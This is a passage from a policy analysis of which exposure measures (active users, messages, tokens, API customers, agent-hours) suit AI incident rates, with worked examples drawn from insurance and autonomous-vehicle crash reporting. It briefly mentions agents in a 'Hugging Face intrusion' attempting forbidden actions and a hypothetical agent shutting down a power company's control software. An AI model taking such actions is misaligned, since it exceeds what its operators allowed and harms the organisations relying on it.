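McClenahan observes that changing an exposure base can make earlier data unusable, which is why insurers rarely do it. Frontier AI has no established base yet, so regulators have more freedom to choose one now than they will after collecting figures for several years.

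### Checking by someone else

Car insurers have traditionally preferred car-years to miles, even though miles track driving more closely. Customers can understate their annual mileage to get a lower premium, but the number of insured cars is harder to misreport. Werner and Modlin expect devices that record driving to reduce this problem, and some long-haul trucking insurance already uses miles.

AI developers gain by overstating exposure, because a larger denominator lowers their incident rate, whereas insurance customers gain by understating it. A developer that inflated its usage figure by 25 percent would cut its rate by 20 percent. An outsider must therefore be able to check the figure, whether through an audit, a meter or independent records.

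This test can conflict with proportionality. The number of lawnmowers in use would track injuries better than sales do, but insurers generally cannot obtain that number. McClenahan writes that even the most reasonable exposure definition is "of no use if it cannot be accurately determined". For a public ranking of AI developers, a rougher figure that outsiders can verify is preferable to a better one they have to take on trust, provided the rougher figure's errors don't systematically favour one kind of firm.

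### Crash reports without miles

The closest precedent for frontier incident reporting is the US system for reporting automated vehicle crashes. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but did not require them to report miles driven. When it published the first data a year later, NHTSA warned that the figures were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven, so they could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

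The IIHS study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 found 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies. Only Waymo had usable mileage, and its driverless crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any of the others, so nobody can tell from these data whether Zoox's crash record was better or worse than Waymo's.

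Using mileage as the exposure measure did not remove the need to clean up the incident count. In the full study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 records and found 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and sometimes reported the same crash as another company. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve automated driving. They judged 78 percent of the remaining 736 too minor for a person to have reported to the police.

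In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised reporting of each company's monthly fleet mileage by location. Teoh and colleagues would also separate driverless from supervised miles. That split would let analysts match each crash to the right kind of driving, and mileage by location would help them allow for differences between cities.

Some in the industry support this. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo backs stronger reporting requirements, though legislation has stalled in Congress. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' trade association, agrees that crash data are of limited use without mileage or vehicle numbers, but it objects to the burden of the current order. California has gone further than the federal government with new rules that require data on miles travelled. Some provisions take effect in stages, according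 to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

### How far public reports differ from mandatory ones

Analysts can also use California's mandatory crash reports to test what they can learn from news coverage alone. Abraham and colleagues compared the reports with automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. They used the same rules for both series, assigning each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. They then checked how often the two series' phases matched.

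The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months. Some matches would occur by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Given how often each series produced each phase, chance alone would yield 9.7 percent agreement:

**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

The news-based series therefore provided almost no information about the phase in the mandatory data. The monthly counts were also weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for reporting delays did not produce a statistically significant match.

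The study's design partly explains the low score. The database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, which put them in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that never appeared in the mandatory data. Agreement therefore could not have exceeded 46 percent, or a kappa of about 0.40. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The news-based series still agrees poorly with the mandatory data, but the exact figure of 0.062 deserves less weight than that general finding.

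This comparison tested the numerator, because it compared two incident counts. Dividing the news-based count by exact mileage would not have recovered the missing crashes. In a separate analysis, Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The raw count was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate per million miles fell. They attribute the difference to growth in driving. However, the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with no change in safety.

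An exposure measure must mean the same thing at every firm. A vehicle-mile passes this test because a mile is the same distance for Waymo as for Zoox. A chatbot query may fail it, because one developer's typical query might be a request to correct a sentence while another's might set an agent working for hours, and each would add one to the denominator.

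## Active users and API customers

A person counts as one active user whether they ask a chatbot to correct a sentence or run an agent all day. User counts are therefore unaffected by differences in query size, but they do not measure how much each person uses the service.

### Daily, weekly and monthly users

An active user is an account or person that used a service at least once in a stated period, usually a day, a week or a month. Longer periods give larger counts. Suppose 100 people use a service every day, another 100 once a week, and another 100 once every four weeks. If their visits are evenly spread, the service has about 118 daily users, 225 weekly users and 300 users per four-week month.

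The published user counts for OpenAI and Google cover different periods. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's October announcement that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

A service's monthly user count can't be smaller than its weekly count, so OpenAI's monthly figure should be at least 1.2 billion, and Gemini's weekly figure should be no higher than its monthly one. OpenAI has more users by either measure, probably by at least 20 percent, but the figures put no upper limit on the gap.

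Comparing one developer's weekly users with another's monthly users can distort incident rates. Suppose developer A has 1.2 billion weekly users, developer B has 1 billion monthly users, and each files 12 reports. Dividing reports by users gives 10 per billion for A and 12 per billion for B. But if only 600 million of B's users are active in a typical week, B's rate per billion weekly users is 20, twice A's.

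News reports sometimes omit the period over which users are counted. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the Gemini figure as 1 billion users. CTV News quotes an OpenAI statement from earlier in 2026 about "more than one billion active users", also without a period.

A weekly user count also covers only one week, whereas incidents accumulate over the year. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more than 900 million for late February 2026. If growth was steady between the published figures, the average for the year to September 2026 was about 970 million, or roughly 50 billion user-weeks (one user active in one week) in total. Dividing the year's incidents by the September figure instead of the average would understate the rate by about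 19 percent. The error would be larger for a company that grew faster.

### Accounts, people and products

Companies can count accounts more easily than people, but the two numbers differ because some people have separate work and personal accounts and some families share one. Suppose companies A and B each serve 100 people, but A's customers hold 120 accounts and B's hold 80. If the same number of each company's customers are harmed, B's rate per account is 50 percent higher.

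Developers may also count signed-out use differently. One might leave it out, while another might count each browser as a user, so a person with a phone and a laptop would count twice. Signed-out use also makes rates for particular groups harder to calculate. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, says it is unknown how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

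Some people use an assistant without opening its app. Google has built Gemini into its search engine, for example, and a count of Gemini app users presumably leaves out people who use it only through Search. If an answer in Search contributed to someone's death, the numerator could include the incident even though the denominator left out the person. Adding everyone who uses Search would make the denominator too large, because many of them barely read the AI's answers.

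Even within one company, it can be unclear which products a user count covers. OpenAI's recap refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", but Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news item, attributes the whole figure to ChatGPT. The usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans, not business plans.

A regulator that wants to compare OpenAI and Google with Anthropic, Meta or xAI should specify the period, the products and how to count signed-out users, and ask every company to count its active users that way. Monthly counts may be the practical choice in Europe, where EU law already requires online platforms to publish them.

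### When people are the right unit

People are the natural unit of exposure for harms that build up over many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues describe news stories about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Treating each message as a separate risk of death would misrepresent how that harm develops.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) supports this view, explaining that some warning signs become clear only across separate conversations. OpenAI introduced short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to later ones, and trained the model to use them. In multi-conversation tests, the model's safe-response performance improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult,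 so they don't indicate how often risk develops this way in ordinary use.

A rate per message can also fall when a developer makes its product more absorbing, even if more users are harmed. Suppose 10 million people send a chatbot a billion messages in a year, and ten of them die in reportable incidents. The developer then changes the product so that the same number of people send two billion messages a year, and the heavier use raises the number of deaths to twelve. Users are now less safe, and the rate per person rises by 20 percent, but the rate per message falls by 40 percent.

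A few users may account for much of the exposure, and a user count doesn't show this. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and less than 2 percent of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 2 percent did so every day, they would account for about a quarter of teenagers' total time on the service. A user count gives each of these heavy users the same weight as a teenager who asks one homework question. For harms linked to prolonged use, a better denominator would be the number of people who exceeded a set number of hours in a week.

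### One problem, two frequencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of three mental health problems. It gives each estimate both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (about 1 in 670) | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 3 |
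| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 7 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% (about 1 in 670) | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) | 5 |

Each problem looks several times more common when measured by share of users than by share of messages. A person counts as affected for the week if they send even one worrying message, while all of their ordinary messages add to the message denominator. If 1,000 people send 50 messages each and ten of one person's messages show signs of distress, the share is 0.1 percent of users but 0.02 percent of messages.

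The two figures for suicidal thinking also use different criteria. For users, OpenAI looked for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while for messages it also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. Applying the narrower criterion to both could only lower the share of messages, so the choice of unit makes at least a threefold difference. The ratio for psychosis or mania is less certain because OpenAI rounded the message share to 0.01 percent. The true ratio could be from about 4 to 15.

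These percentages also depend on OpenAI's detection system, which can't catch enough real cases without some false alarms. Suppose 0.10 percent of users truly show signs of suicidal intent, and the system catches all of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. OpenAI would report 0.15 percent, and a third of the flagged users would be false alarms. Another developer with a stricter system could report a much lower share for the same population.

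OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. Its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations contains no newer percentages. If the 0.15 percent share still held, it would equal about 1.8 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users. But the share may be out of date, because user numbers have grown by about half since the estimate, and the models and their users may have changed.

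### From weekly users to a trend in self-harm conversations

Mengesha and colleagues based their self-harm case study on the 0.15 percent figure and estimated 4 million relevant US conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They built the exposure estimate in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users for each month and assumed that about 18 percent were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent. The result grew from about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
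3. They assumed that 0.15 percent of those users had a relevant conversation each week, and added up the weeks.

The result is closer to a count of user-weeks than of conversations. Someone who had five such conversations in one week counts once, and someone whose conversation continued into a second week counts twice, as the paper acknowledges. The paper applies the same 0.15 percent throughout both years, so exposure tripled only because the estimated number of users tripled. The estimate contains no evidence on whether users became more or less likely to discuss self-harm.

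To estimate harm, they multiplied exposure by the share of undesired responses, which they put at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. These shares come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations. OpenAI selects its automated test cases for difficulty and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Both harm estimates are therefore probably too high, although the trend could still be right if they are overstated by a similar degree.

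Mengesha and colleagues classify the result as "Mitigating", their term for growing exposure with steady or falling harm per unit of exposure. Harm per conversation had fallen by almost half. They then simulated the uncertainty, assuming the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "Unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "Escalating" 9.8 percent. They describe their confidence as medium.

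The annual total rose by two thirds, but weekly harm rose and then fell, ending the two years slightly below where it began. On the paper's own inputs, about 51,000 people a week had relevant conversations in January 2024, and about 31,000 of them received harmful responses. By December 2025, about 365,000 people a week had relevant conversations, and about 29,000 of them received harmful responses. The paper notes that its method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator using quarterly figures would have seen the improvement much sooner.

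Incident collections capture almost none of this activity. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD's news-based monitor, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. Surveys and developers' data are more useful than incident reports for tracking poor responses in private conversations.

### API customers

An API customer is an organisation or account whose software sends requests to a model through a programming interface. A student with a weekend project counts as one customer, and so does a company that builds the model into an app and resells access to millions of people.

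Suppose developer A has 1,000 customers. One is a reseller whose app serves 4.9 million people, and each of the other 999 serves 100. Developer B has 10,000 customers, each serving 100 people. A's models reach about 5 million people and B's reach 1 million. If both cause one incident per million people, A has 5 incidents and B has 1. Per thousand customers, A has 5 incidents and B has 0.1, so A looks 50 times worse although the models are equally safe.

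Published customer figures may also include businesses that don't use the API and only buy ChatGPT accounts for their staff. CTV News quotes OpenAI as saying that more than two million businesses use its products, and Sina gives a figure of 2.5 million by late September.

Counts of developers have changed meaning over time. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports that at its 2025 conference OpenAI compared 2 million weekly developers in 2023 with 4 million who "have built with OpenAI" by 2025. The earlier figure counts people active in a given week, while the later one appears to be cumulative and would include people who had stopped. Even if the two were comparable, the number of developers would have doubled while the text passing through the API grew thirtyfold, so a customer count would have missed most of the growth in use.

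Customer counts fit best when an incident strikes one organisation's systems and depends on how that organisation set up the model. An example is an agent that shuts down a power company's control software because the company gave it too much access. An analyst could ask:

> Among organisations that let developer A's models change their operational systems, how many suffer a serious disruption caused by a model each quarter?

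This question excludes customers who use the model only to draft emails. It still counts a small water utility and a national grid operator equally, so the analyst should separate customers by size where there is enough data.

A fault in the model itself can affect many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, notes that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If one faulty update disrupts 500 customers, dividing 500 by the total number of customers gives the share affected. It doesn't measure how often the developer releases faulty updates, because all 500 disruptions came from the same update.

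### Spending as a substitute

Unlike a customer count, spending gives large customers more weight than small ones. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300 percent in 2025, and they use the increase as a sign of insurers' growing exposure.

Prices distort spending just as wages distort payroll, so a developer that charges more for the same work looks safer. Price changes also distort trends. If spending quadruples in a year while prices halve, use grows eightfold. Incidents that rise in proportion to use would then double per dollar, even though no model became less safe.

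Revenue also leaves out most consumer use. OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so about one user in eighteen paid. Businesses supplied more than 40 percent of the company's revenue. If a free user died after a conversation with ChatGPT, the death would add to the incident count even though the user had added little or nothing to the revenue used to calculate the rate.

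Spending is most useful as an exposure measure for business customers on similar contracts, over a period when prices barely change. Public companies report revenue in audited filings, although company-wide totals may not separate AI models from other products. An analyst who knows the prices can divide revenue by price to estimate the volume of use, which is usually a better measure of exposure than revenue.

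## Queries and tokens

Queries and tokens measure the volume of use directly, so they don't depend on prices or on how many people share an account. A query is one message or request sent to a model. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or produces.

### From a request to an answer

A developer can count use at several points between a request and the model's answer:

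1. A person or a customer's software sends a request, which counts as one query.
2. The service adds other text, such as the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached files. A tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, converts everything into input tokens.
3. The model processes the input. If the opening stretch matches a recent request's, the service can reuse stored work instead of repeating it. The tokens in that stretch are cached tokens.
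4. The model produces output tokens one at a time, each based on the input and the output so far. Many models begin with working notes, most of which the user never sees. These reasoning tokens usually count as output.
5. The model writes the visible answer, also in output tokens.

An agent can go through this cycle many times for one message. To open a file or run a program, the model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model along with the history so far.

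Developers already count tokens because many business customers pay by the token. Adi's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* lists September prices for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Caching changes the price per token, and reasoning changes how many output tokens the customer uses.

Suppose one person asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and another asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a payment system. The agent calls the model 40 times, and each call includes an average of 50,000 tokens of code and history, most of them cached.

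| | Short question | Coding task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to the model | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Uncached input tokens | 500 | 200,000 | 400 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 1,800,000 | – |
| Reasoning tokens | 100 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Visible output tokens | 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| All tokens | 700 | 2,050,000 | About 2,900 |

The two uses involve the same number of messages, but the coding task uses about 2,900 times as many tokens. The number of queries is also ambiguous, because a developer that counts every call to the model as a query would record 40 queries for the coding task.

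Cached tokens make a large difference too. Excluding them reduces the coding task from 2.05 million tokens to 250,000. If two developers handled only tasks like this one and had the same number of incidents, the one that counted cached tokens would report a rate about an eighth of the other's.

### What developers publish

Few message counts are public. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in mid-2025, when the service had more than 700 million weekly users. That is an average of roughly 25 messages per user each week.

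OpenAI later found, in a 0.1 percent sample of recent accounts, that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. Its report on the second quarter of 2026 ranks countries by messages per person, but an analyst cannot calculate total messages from ranks.

An outsider could estimate daily messages by scaling the 2025 figure to OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That gives about 4.3 billion messages a day if messages per user stayed the same, or 6.4 billion if they rose by half. For the same number of incidents, the incident rate would be a third lower under the second estimate.

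Google announced in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that queries in the Gemini app had tripled since the previous quarter, without giving a total.

Market shares can partly fill this gap, because comparing two developers requires only their relative exposure. Rijo reports how US prompts were divided among seven AI assistants, as estimated by the audience-measurement company Comscore. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. If each had the same number of US incidents in June, Gemini's rate per prompt would be about 1.7 times ChatGPT's. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so analysts cannot tell how reliable that ratio is.

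Token volumes are easier to find, but they cover different products. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Google's total for all products, Dresser's *The next phase of enterprise AI* gives OpenAI's figure, and Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, gives Microsoft's. The table converts each figure to a 30-day month.

| Developer | Published figure | What it covers | Tokens per 30 days |
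|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nearly 32 billion a minute, October 2026 | Customers' direct API use of Google's own models | About 1,380 trillion |
| Google | More than 3.2 quadrillion a month, 2026 | All consumer and developer AI products | More than 3,200 trillion |
| OpenAI | More than 15 billion a minute, spring 2026 | Its APIs | More than 650 trillion |
| Microsoft | Over 250 customers projected to pass 1 trillion a year each, early 2026 | Only those customers | At least 20 trillion, if the projection holds |

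In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its planned share sale contains no token volumes.

OpenAI's 15 billion tokens a minute come to about 650 trillion in a 30-day month. Google's monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion is about five times that, but it includes consumer products and OpenAI's figure does not. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* compared the same two kinds of total in October 2025.

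Comparing only API traffic gives a very different result. According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's API handled 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026, which is about 690 trillion a month. Google and OpenAI had nearly equal API traffic in the spring. Google's then doubled in two quarters, so an analyst who compared its October figure with OpenAI's spring figure would wrongly conclude that Google had handled twice as much traffic all along.

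This conversion does not correct for the two companies' different tokenizers, and their headline totals do not separate input from output tokens or cached from uncached ones. Strauss and O'Reilly also note that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An industry total would include the tokens from those sales twice if both Anthropic and the cloud company counted them, and would omit them if neither did.

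Mistakes about the period a token count covers can be larger than any of these differences. Tunguz describes Google's API volume in late 2025 as an annualised 430 trillion tokens, but 10 billion tokens a minute comes to about 430 trillion a month. An analyst who treated 430 trillion as a year's exposure would overstate Google's incident rate twelvefold.

Token volumes are also growing much faster than the number of users. Rijo reports that Google's API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, while monthly users of the Gemini app rose by 54 percent. OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the following spring. As with user counts, an annual incident rate therefore needs a total for the whole year, not the latest figure scaled up.

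### Harms that can arise from one answer

Queries suit harms that a single answer can cause. If a model gives someone workable instructions for a weapon, the opportunity for harm was the request, and neither the length of the answer nor the number of other people using the service changes that. An analyst could ask:

> Among requests to developer A's models for help in making a biological weapon, how many receive usable, expert-level help each year?

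Most answers counted this way would be near misses under SB 53, which requires a report only if catastrophic harm follows. Counting them would still give a regulator far more data than counting catastrophes, because there should be none in almost every year.

The number of queries also depends on product design. Suppose A's chatbot answers at once, while B's asks two clarifying questions first, so that B's users send three messages for each one A's users send. If both chatbots cause one harmful outcome per million completed requests, B's rate per message is a third of A's. Clarifying questions may well prevent some harm, but B's rate would be lower even if they prevented none.

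A user can also split a dangerous request into ten innocent-looking ones. This adds ten queries to the denominator for a single attempt, and perhaps none of the ten answers is dangerous on its own. For this kind of misuse, a conversation or an account is a better unit than a query.

Automated requests can inflate a query count. A retailer's software might send a model a million product reviews a day to sort into positive and negative. These requests create almost no opportunity for weapons assistance, but they could easily outnumber all of a small developer's other requests. Counting only messages written by people would remove most of them, but it would also exclude messages from people who use the model through a customer's app, unless that customer labels its traffic.

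### What makes token counts rise

Token counts, unlike query counts, give a long task more weight than a short one. This makes them a reasonable guide to how much work a single model does on one kind of task. They are much less reliable for comparing developers or successive models.

#### Tokenizers

Each tokenizer has its own vocabulary of words and word fragments, so a word that is one token in one tokenizer may be several in another. Suppose developer A's tokenizer splits a document into 1,000 tokens and developer B's splits it into 1,200. If both developers process identical documents and have the same number of incidents, B's incident rate per token is 17 percent lower.

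The difference between two tokenizers' counts can vary with the material. A tokenizer tends to split text into more tokens when the language was rare in the data used to build it, so a developer may record more tokens for a conversation in Gujarati than for the same conversation in English. Developers also choose their own ways of converting images and audio into tokens. Trout and colleagues therefore warn that token counts are not uniform across providers or kinds of data.

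Strauss and O'Reilly want a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies' revenue and costs. They point out that US oil and gas producers already have to report production, prices and costs using shared definitions. A shared definition of a token would also help with incident rates, but it would not be enough. A barrel of oil is useful to its buyer however long it took to extract, but a model can use many more tokens on the same piece of work, even when they are all counted correctly.

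#### Longer reasoning

Suppose a developer's model completes a million tasks in a month, uses 2,000 tokens for each, and causes ten incidents. The developer then releases a model that reasons for longer and uses 10,000 tokens per task. It completes the same tasks and also causes ten incidents.

The rate per task is unchanged at ten incidents per million, but total tokens rise from 2 billion to 10 billion, so the rate per billion tokens falls from five to one. This is an 80 percent drop with no gain in safety. Even if the new model caused 40 incidents, four times as many as the old one, its rate per token would still be 20 percent lower.

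Using fewer tokens distorts the rate in the opposite direction. If a developer found a way to do the same work with half the tokens and had the same number of incidents, its incident rate per token would double, and it would look worse for having become more efficient.

Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal improvements in performance. A rise in total tokens can therefore reflect more computation per task as well as real growth in use. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected in October 2025 that Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month mostly reflected computing effort. In the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai told investors that Gemini 3 Pro was processing three times as many tokens a day as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could mean that people were giving the new model three times as much work, which would triple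 exposure, or that the model was using three times as many tokens on the same work, which would leave the number of completed tasks unchanged.

Longer reasoning may sometimes create opportunities for harm. An agent that keeps working on a problem has more chances to try something forbidden, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. But the danger comes from its actions, and 1,000 tokens of private reasoning may involve no actions.

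Developers could correct for reasoning length by running an old and a new model on the same tasks. If the new model used five times as many tokens, an analyst would divide its token total by five before comparing incident rates. The tasks would have to resemble customers' work, because a model may reason at length about mathematics and barely at all about a recipe.

#### Automated traffic

Agents can account for nearly all of a token count. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agentic work through Codex, its coding agent, made up 99.8 percent of the output tokens used each week across the company. If all other work grew tenfold, total output would rise by less than 2 percent. Dividing incidents in ordinary staff conversations by this total would produce a rate that depended almost entirely on how much code the agents were writing.

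OpenAI's customers probably have a different mix, but the same problem arises wherever a company adds a model to a widely used product. Trout and colleagues think Google's totals are particularly inflated by AI in Search, where a summary above the results uses tokens even if nobody reads it.

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use. They averaged the growth of several usage series, including tokens, messages, users and business spending, and compared it with the growth of news reports, lawsuits and developers' enforcement figures. From 2023 to 2025, their usage index rose about 19-fold and their incident index rose less than fourfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by 80 percent.

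This resembles the fall in the reasoning example, but longer reasoning cannot fully explain it, because usage still rose at least 15-fold when Trout and colleagues left out any one series, including tokens. The incident index is weaker. They describe it as very noisy, and it combines actual harms with attempts that developers blocked. The result is some evidence that use is growing faster than visible incidents, but an average of users, messages, tokens and dollars has no unit that a regulator could apply to two companies.

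### Counting only high-risk requests

A developer can count only the queries flagged by a classifier, an automated system that detects requests on subjects such as biological weapons or hacking. This count fits the hazard better than a count of all queries, for the same reason that conversations about self-harm are a better denominator for some deaths than all conversations.

A developer knows how many requests its classifier flagged, but not how many were dangerous. As with OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users, the number flagged depends on the classifier's misses and false alarms. In the table, two developers receive the same number of dangerous requests but use different classifiers.

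| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Dangerous requests | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share of dangerous requests flagged | 90% | 99% |
| Share of other requests flagged | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Total flagged | 1.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per million flagged requests | 10 | 1.7 |

B looks six times safer because five sixths of its flagged requests were harmless, but both developers had ten incidents from the same number of dangerous requests. A developer could lower its published rate just by setting its classifier to flag more requests.

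If the classifier's error rates are known, an analyst can estimate the true number of dangerous requests:

**dangerous requests = (flagged requests − f × all requests) ÷ (c − f)**

*c* is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of other requests it flags. The formula gives 1 million for both developers, but it is very sensitive to *f* because harmless requests are so much more common. If the analyst believed B's *f* was 0.45 percent when it was actually 0.5 percent, the estimate would be about 1.5 million, 50 percent above the true number.

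Developers use classifiers to block dangerous requests as well as to count them. If A blocks everything its classifier flags, all ten of its incidents must come from the 100,000 dangerous requests that the classifier missed. The denominator, which counts only flagged requests, would then include none of the requests that led to incidents.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests would help, but the sample would have to be large. Only about one in 10,000 of A's unflagged requests is one the classifier missed, so a sample of a million would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the number missed to within roughly 20 percent.

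Flagged requests do not all carry the same risk, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. Google at first restricted its Gemini 4 Carbon model to trusted cyber defenders, according to Rijo. A classifier might flag a large share of those customers' ordinary work, which would lower Google's incident rate per flagged request, but a regulator would learn little from those requests about misuse by the public. Flagged requests from vetted security customers should therefore be counted separately.

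Investment in detection can also change these figures over time. Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation figures, which include notices it received and actions it took, grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by an eighth, which might suggest slightly less misuse per message. Misuse per message may have fallen further than the ratio did because, as Trout and colleagues point out, companies find more violations when they invest more in looking for them.

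To compare developers, a regulator could specify one classifier and have every company run it on a random sample of requests, including those its own safeguards blocked. The classifier would still make mistakes, and its false alarms would vary with each company's mix of customers, but no company could improve its rate by adjusting the threshold. Whenever the regulator replaced the classifier, companies would need to run the old and new versions on the same month's sample so that analysts could connect the two series.

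## Agent-hours and agent runs

Agent-hours measure how long agents worked, which query and token counts don't. Ten agents working at once for an hour make ten agent-hours.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, the search took about 19,950 agent-hours (950 × 21), as much as one agent working without a break for two years and three months. The total is lower if some agents started late or stopped early. An analyst who measured exposure by elapsed time would record only 21 hours, the same as for a single agent running that long.

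### Which hours to count

An agent spends part of a run waiting for its tools or for a person. In a four-hour run, for example, the model might read and write tokens for one hour, wait an hour and a half for programs it has started, and wait another hour and a half for someone to approve a step. The table shows the incident rate under three counting rules if one in 100,000 such runs causes an incident.

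| Time counted | Agent-hours per run | Incidents per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All elapsed time | 4 | 2.5 |
| Model active or tools running | 2.5 | 4 |
| Model active only | 1 | 10 |

The middle rule suits loss-of-control incidents best. A program that an agent started can do damage while the model waits for it to finish, but an agent waiting for approval can usually do very little. Counting approval time would also make a developer look safer if its staff were slow to reply.

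Developers can apply this rule to agents running on their own computers. When a customer runs an agent through the API, the developer usually sees only a series of requests. It can't tell whether a ten-minute gap means that a tool was running, a person was away or the run had ended. A comparison of internal and external agent-hours may therefore have to use the model's active time for both.

Agents can also start other agents, known as subagents, to do parts of a task. If an agent works for two hours and starts five subagents that work for an hour each, the total is seven agent-hours. A developer that counted only the agent a person started would record two agent-hours.

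### Why speed matters

A fast agent takes more actions per hour than a slow one. Suppose a developer's agents complete a set of tasks in 100,000 agent-hours and cause ten incidents, a rate of 100 per million agent-hours. If a new model does the same tasks in half the time and also causes ten incidents, the rate doubles to 200 per million, even though the work and the number of incidents are the same.

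Longer reasoning, by contrast, lowers the hourly incident rate, because a model that thinks for longer before each step spends more hours on the same task. It also lowers the rate per token.

Speed also depends on things that have little to do with the model's behaviour, such as the chips it runs on and how many other users share them. An agent-hour at one company may therefore contain several times as many actions as one at another. Developers could show these differences by publishing average tool calls per agent-hour alongside total agent-hours. A tool call is a single instruction from the model to other software, such as a command to open a file or run a test.

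### Runs, tool calls and outside actions

An analyst could also divide incidents by the number of runs, tool calls or outside actions. An outside action is a tool call that affects a system beyond the agent's own working environment, such as sending an email or changing another organisation's data. In this invented comparison, developer A's agents do short tasks and developer B's do long ones.

| | Developer A | Developer B | A's rate | B's rate |
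|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Runs | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 per million | 1,000 per million |
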